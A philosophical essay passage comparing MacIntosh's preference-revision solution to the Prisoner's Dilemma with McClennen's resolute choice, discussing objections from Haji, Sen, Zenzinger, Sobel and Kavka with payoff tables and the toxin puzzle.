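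Haji assumes that when players are transparent, their choices are no longer independent. His comparison therefore doesn't cover MacIntosh's case, in which the players are transparent but their acts remain independent. In that setting, resolute players do better than maximizers, though McClennen still has to show that rational players can be resolute.

Haji's other criticism, which he calls the preference problem, concerns what resolute players want when they act. If they act on their preferences about outcomes, they will defect. If they have stronger preferences about carrying out plans, they will cooperate, but Haji denies that they are then in a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma. They might have both sets of preferences and act on the weaker one, but McClennen considers that irrational. Haji suggests a theory on which only some preferences are rational and people should act on those even when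 others are stronger. He leaves open whether such a theory would be acceptable and thinks McClennen would reject it.

If Haji is right that resolute players are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they rank the outcomes in the standard way, McClennen has to give up his claim to have solved it, though the players would still get 3 each.

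## Preference revision, and how far it differs from resolute choice

MacIntosh thinks resolutions fail because they don't change the player's preferences. He proposes applying the standard of maximizing to preferences as well as to acts.

### The rule

In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh holds that it is rational to keep a set of preferences only if having a different set would not better satisfy the original preferences. He also holds that a choice is rational if it maximizes on the preferences the person has when choosing, provided those preferences are themselves rational.

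Most preferences pass this test, because wanting something usually makes people try to get it. The preferences in the Prisoner's Dilemma fail it when the players are transparent, because a player who replaces them gets a payoff of 3 rather than 2 from someone who cooperates only with the like-minded.

People ordinarily come to want something because they think it is good, because it is like other things they want, or because it will help them get those things. In his 1992 paper, MacIntosh adds another reason, that wanting it is itself useful. A prisoner may come to want to cooperate because having that preference leads to a shorter sentence. The prisoner then wants to cooperate for its own sake, not as a means to the shorter sentence. MacIntosh uses this distinction to explain why the new preference lasts.

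### Why liking joint cooperation best is not enough

In 1974 Amartya Sen described two rankings that a moral person might have in place of the original one. He thought two people who acted on either ranking would do better even by their original preferences.

| Ranking | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Only you defect | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only you cooperate |
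| Assurance | Both cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect | Only you cooperate |
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |

The other-regarding player always cooperates. In *Co-operative Solutions*, MacIntosh points out that nobody with the original preferences has a reason to become such a player. The change lowers your payoff from 2 to 1 against a defector and from 4 to 3 against another other-regarding player.

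The assurance ranking is more promising. Sen thought that two players with this ranking who knew each other to be rational could count on each other to cooperate. MacIntosh disagrees if they choose in secret. He gives the four outcomes values of 40, 30, 20 and 10, from best to worst, and supposes that the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating is then worth half of 40 plus half of 10, and defecting is worth half of 30 plus half of 20, so both are worth 25. With these values, cooperating is better only if the other player is more likely to cooperate than to defect. You can't work out whether they are from their preferences, because they are trying to work out the same thing about you.

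The difficulty disappears if the choices are public, since either player can cooperate first and the other will follow. But MacIntosh notes that even then, an assurance player will cooperate with an other-regarding player, and so get 3 instead of the 4 that the original preferences would have yielded.

MacIntosh also rejects a compromise in which players keep their original ranking of outcomes and add a moral ranking of actions. They would then prefer lone defection to joint cooperation on one ranking and the reverse on the other. He argues that the new preferences have to replace the old ones.

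### The five-part ordering

MacIntosh proposes that each player come to want the following, from most to least preferred:

1. To defect against anyone they know has defected, will defect or probably will, and against anyone who always cooperates or always defects.
2. For both players to cooperate.
3. To cooperate with anyone who chooses as if their own top two preferences were the two above, unless that person is a known or likely defector.
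4. To be the only one who defects, when the other player is such a person.
5. To be the only one who cooperates.

Suppose you and another player both have this ordering, both know that you share it, and choose in secret. Defecting won't satisfy your first preference, because the other player isn't a likely defector and doesn't always make the same move. Cooperating satisfies your third preference, and defecting satisfies only your fourth, so you already have enough reason to cooperate. The other player has the same reason, so cooperating will probably satisfy your second preference too, and you both cooperate.

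The assurance ranking lacks the third preference. You can cooperate with a suitable person whatever they do, but joint cooperation also depends on them.

The original payoffs show what you gain by revising.

| The other player | You keep your preferences | You revise them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defector | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Fellow reviser | 2 | 3 |

Revising preferences never lowers a player's payoff here, and it adds one unit whenever the other player has revised too. Gauthier's constrained maximizer gets the same payoffs, as MacIntosh intended.

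### Circularity and suspicion

Richmond Campbell, a philosopher who wrote on Gauthier's theory, pointed out a circularity problem in proposals of this kind. If each player prefers to cooperate only if the other prefers to cooperate, neither has a preference yet, and nothing gives either of them one.

MacIntosh claims to avoid this circularity in defining the preferences, in deciding to adopt them and in making the final choice. The definition isn't circular, because the third preference refers to the first two, which don't refer back to it. You don't have to wait for the other player to revise first, because you lose nothing by revising if they don't. And when you finally choose, you cooperate because of what the other player prefers, so you needn't know what they will do.

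The last of these claims is open to doubt. MacIntosh does not test his ordering against mutual suspicion, so the following test is not his. Suppose two revisers each suspect that the other will defect, and each knows about the other's suspicion. Each then has grounds for treating the other as a likely defector, so their first preference is to defect. Their third preference doesn't apply, because it excludes likely defectors. Both therefore defect, which confirms their suspicions.

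So players who suspect each other can still both defect and confirm their suspicions, as in the assurance game. But the ordering improves on the assurance ranking when players have no evidence about whether the other will defect. If "likely" means more probable than not, a player who thinks the odds are even doesn't count the other as a likely defector, so the third preference favours cooperating.

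MacIntosh might answer that a baseless suspicion isn't knowledge, but a player who knows the other is suspicious has a good basis for expecting defection. MacIntosh included likely defectors in the clause to protect a player who learns at the last moment that the other has made a mistake, or that something has prevented them from acting on their preferences. If he limited the clause to such accidents, it would no longer cover defecting out of fear, and two revisers who made no mistakes would have no ground for defecting on each other.

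### Whether the new preferences would last

A resolution lapses because the player still judges it by their old preferences. Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, argues that new preferences are no more reliable. (The Foole is the character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it pays.) If people can change their preferences at will, they can change them again after the other player has cooperated. A prudent first mover will fear this and defect.

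MacIntosh had given the basis of a reply in *Two Gauthiers?*. A person who no longer ranks a shorter prison sentence above cooperating with a cooperator has no reason to go back to wanting to defect. Going back would serve the old preferences, but the person now decides by the new ones. MacIntosh makes the same point in 1992 about a country that comes to prefer retaliating if attacked. Once the country wants retaliation for its own sake, the threat's failure to deter an attack gives it no reason to stop wanting to retaliate.

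This answers Zenzinger only if people change their preferences just when they have a reason to, and their preferences don't also drift or vary with mood. Suppose the first mover thinks the second mover's new preferences will last with probability r. With the original payoffs, cooperating first is worth 3r + 1(1 − r), or 1 + 2r, and defecting is worth 2, so cooperating is better when r is above one half. Zenzinger anticipates a reply based on such probabilities, and says MacIntosh would still have to show that prudent people should trust their estimates rather than simply avoid the worst outcome.

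In the 2013 paper, MacIntosh says people should go back on a commitment if they discover that they were wrong to think it could influence the other player, or if a new situation arises in which changing their preferences again would best serve their new preferences. The fact that the commitment has already had its effect is not a reason to reconsider it.

### Constraint, and preferences that are easy to satisfy

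Gauthier held that moral conduct constrains the pursuit of one's own interest, and Zenzinger objects that someone who revises their preferences and then does what they want shows no constraint. MacIntosh replies that moral acts are those people ought to perform whether or not they *initially* want to. Cooperating qualifies because it goes against the player's original interests. He also denies that acting on a preference is always selfish. Acting on a preference can be moral if people can satisfy it only by following a moral principle or by benefiting someone else.

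The five-part ordering is an odd model of moral character. Its top preference is to defect against people who always cooperate, since they will cooperate anyway. MacIntosh says openly that it is in players' interests not to want to exploit "certain" others. His argument gives people a reason to be fair to those who would otherwise defect against them, but not to those who always cooperate.

Another objection is that if players may change what they want, they could choose to want something easy to get. A prisoner could come to regard cooperating, or defecting, as life's greatest achievement and be sure of success. MacIntosh answers that utility only measures how people rank outcomes, and isn't a kind of happiness that rational people try to accumulate. Players who want short prison terms have reason to adopt a new preference only if having it makes short terms more likely, and a love of defecting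 for its own sake wouldn't do that.

The reply rules out easy preferences but allows more than one preference ordering. One variant MacIntosh accepts is a preference for following a principle like Gauthier's with anyone who has a similar preference. Any set of preferences that had the same effect on other players would work equally well.

### Whether people can revise their preferences

In his 1992 paper, MacIntosh likens revising a preference to changing a belief, and doesn't think people do it by an act of will. People who see good evidence of rain come to believe it is raining without deciding to, and ideally rational people would change their preferences just as directly when they saw that doing so would benefit them.

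Howard Sobel raised a difficulty for this comparison. The usefulness of a preference seems to be a reason to want to have it, which is not the same as having it. MacIntosh replies that in these special situations it is also a reason to have the preference. He adds that people who don't respond to such reasons could arrange to be conditioned, if the benefit outweighed the drawbacks. With the payoffs used here, conditioning would be worth up to one unit to a player sure of meeting a fellow reviser, and up to half a unit to one who thought the chance of that was even.

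If a player needs to fall back on conditioning, the solution is no longer endogenous, because conditioning is an outside device. But the player would still cooperate willingly.

MacIntosh describes Sobel as sceptical about the whole proposal, and thinks Sobel may have believed that people want to stay true to who they are. MacIntosh says that if someone's strongest preference is not to change, changing wouldn't maximize, so his rule wouldn't recommend it. This makes the proposal consistent, but leaves such a person with a payoff of 2.

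Gregory Kavka objected that even an ideally rational person would have to arrange the change, and that it would be a form of corruption. His toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. Someone offers you a million dollars tonight if you intend to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you briefly ill. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. MacIntosh says you should come to prefer drinking it, so you would drink it even after getting the money. You would make the smallest change that works, preferring only the nausea you had to intend to earn the million, not nausea in general. He answers the corruption charge by arguing that you can't condemn the change on the basis of your old preferences, since they required it.

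By 2013 MacIntosh had a more ambitious argument. Suppose a theory requires people to do whatever advances their aims, but forbids them to intend any act that would set those aims back. Suppose also that a pill would produce such an intention, and that having the intention would advance the person's aims. MacIntosh says that the theory both requires and forbids taking the pill, and is therefore false. The argument assumes that a ban on an intention is also a ban on bringing it about. A defender of the standard theory could reject that assumption and say that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational, as MacIntosh had allowed in *Preference's Progress*.

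### Comparing the two theories

MacIntosh's account of how his work relates to McClennen's changed over time. In 1989 he warned readers not to confuse preference revision with McClennen's resolutions. In *Co-operative Solutions*, he cited McClennen's 1985 and 1988 papers as examples of the view that it is irrational for players to keep their original preferences. In *Preference's Progress*, he said his own work "can be read as an elaboration and defence" of the view in McClennen's 1988 paper. A year later, however, he was unsure whether McClennen's players change their preferences.

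| | McClennen | MacIntosh |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The player adopts a plan and ranks actions as parts of it. The ranking of outcomes stays the same. | The player's preferences, including those about their own acts |
| When it changes | When the player adopts the plan | Before the other player acts, when the player sees that revising will pay |
| Whether the final act maximizes | Yes on preferences among actions, no on preferences among outcomes considered apart from the plan | Yes, on the preferences the player then has |
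| What prevents backsliding | The player rejects separability and so doesn't treat the choice as a new problem. | The player may reconsider, but now prefers to cooperate. |

The contrast in the first row depends partly on what counts as an outcome. MacIntosh counts people's acts as part of the outcome. If McClennen's second mover did the same, they could say they prefer getting 3 by carrying out the plan to getting 4 by breaking it. Cooperating would then be the maximizing choice for them too.

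One might resist this by adapting MacIntosh's argument against Sen. The second mover's separate rankings of outcomes and actions look like the conflict MacIntosh found in players who add a moral ranking to their original one. But McClennen can answer that one ranking applies outside the plan and the other within it. MacIntosh defends the toxin drinker in much the same way, arguing that nausea that follows the right intention and reward is part of a different package from ordinary nausea, so a person can consistently want one and not the other.

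The two positions came closer still in 2013, when MacIntosh wrote that prisoners must come to care more about keeping promises than about minimizing their jail time. This preference depends on the past, since a player who had made no promise would have none to keep. It satisfies separability only if the earlier promise counts as part of the present outcome. If McClennen described outcomes that way, he would have little reason to reject separability.

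The two players still differ in that McClennen's keeps the old preferences for any choice that no plan covers, whereas MacIntosh's has given some of them up. Suppose that after the game you find an unexpected chance to take another unit from the other player, who will never know. No plan covers this, and nobody's behaviour depended on what you would do, so a resolute player with purely selfish preferences would take it. A reviser who now wanted to treat fellow revisers fairly in general would not. But MacIntosh recommends the smallest change in preferences that works, and a reviser who now cared only about cooperating in the game itself would also take the unit.

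The bargain in which the other player is only 80 per cent likely to cooperate first is a better test. Under MacIntosh's rule, you should acquire a preference for keeping your side whatever happens, because the expected payoff is 2.6, compared with 2 without the bargain. You would then cooperate even if the other player defected, and get 1. A resolute player who chose the plan with the highest expected payoff would do the same. But if people can be resolute only when their later selves also gain, as Lotito reads McClennen, a resolute player would defect if the other player did. The other player would foresee this and refuse the bargain, leaving the resolute player with 2.
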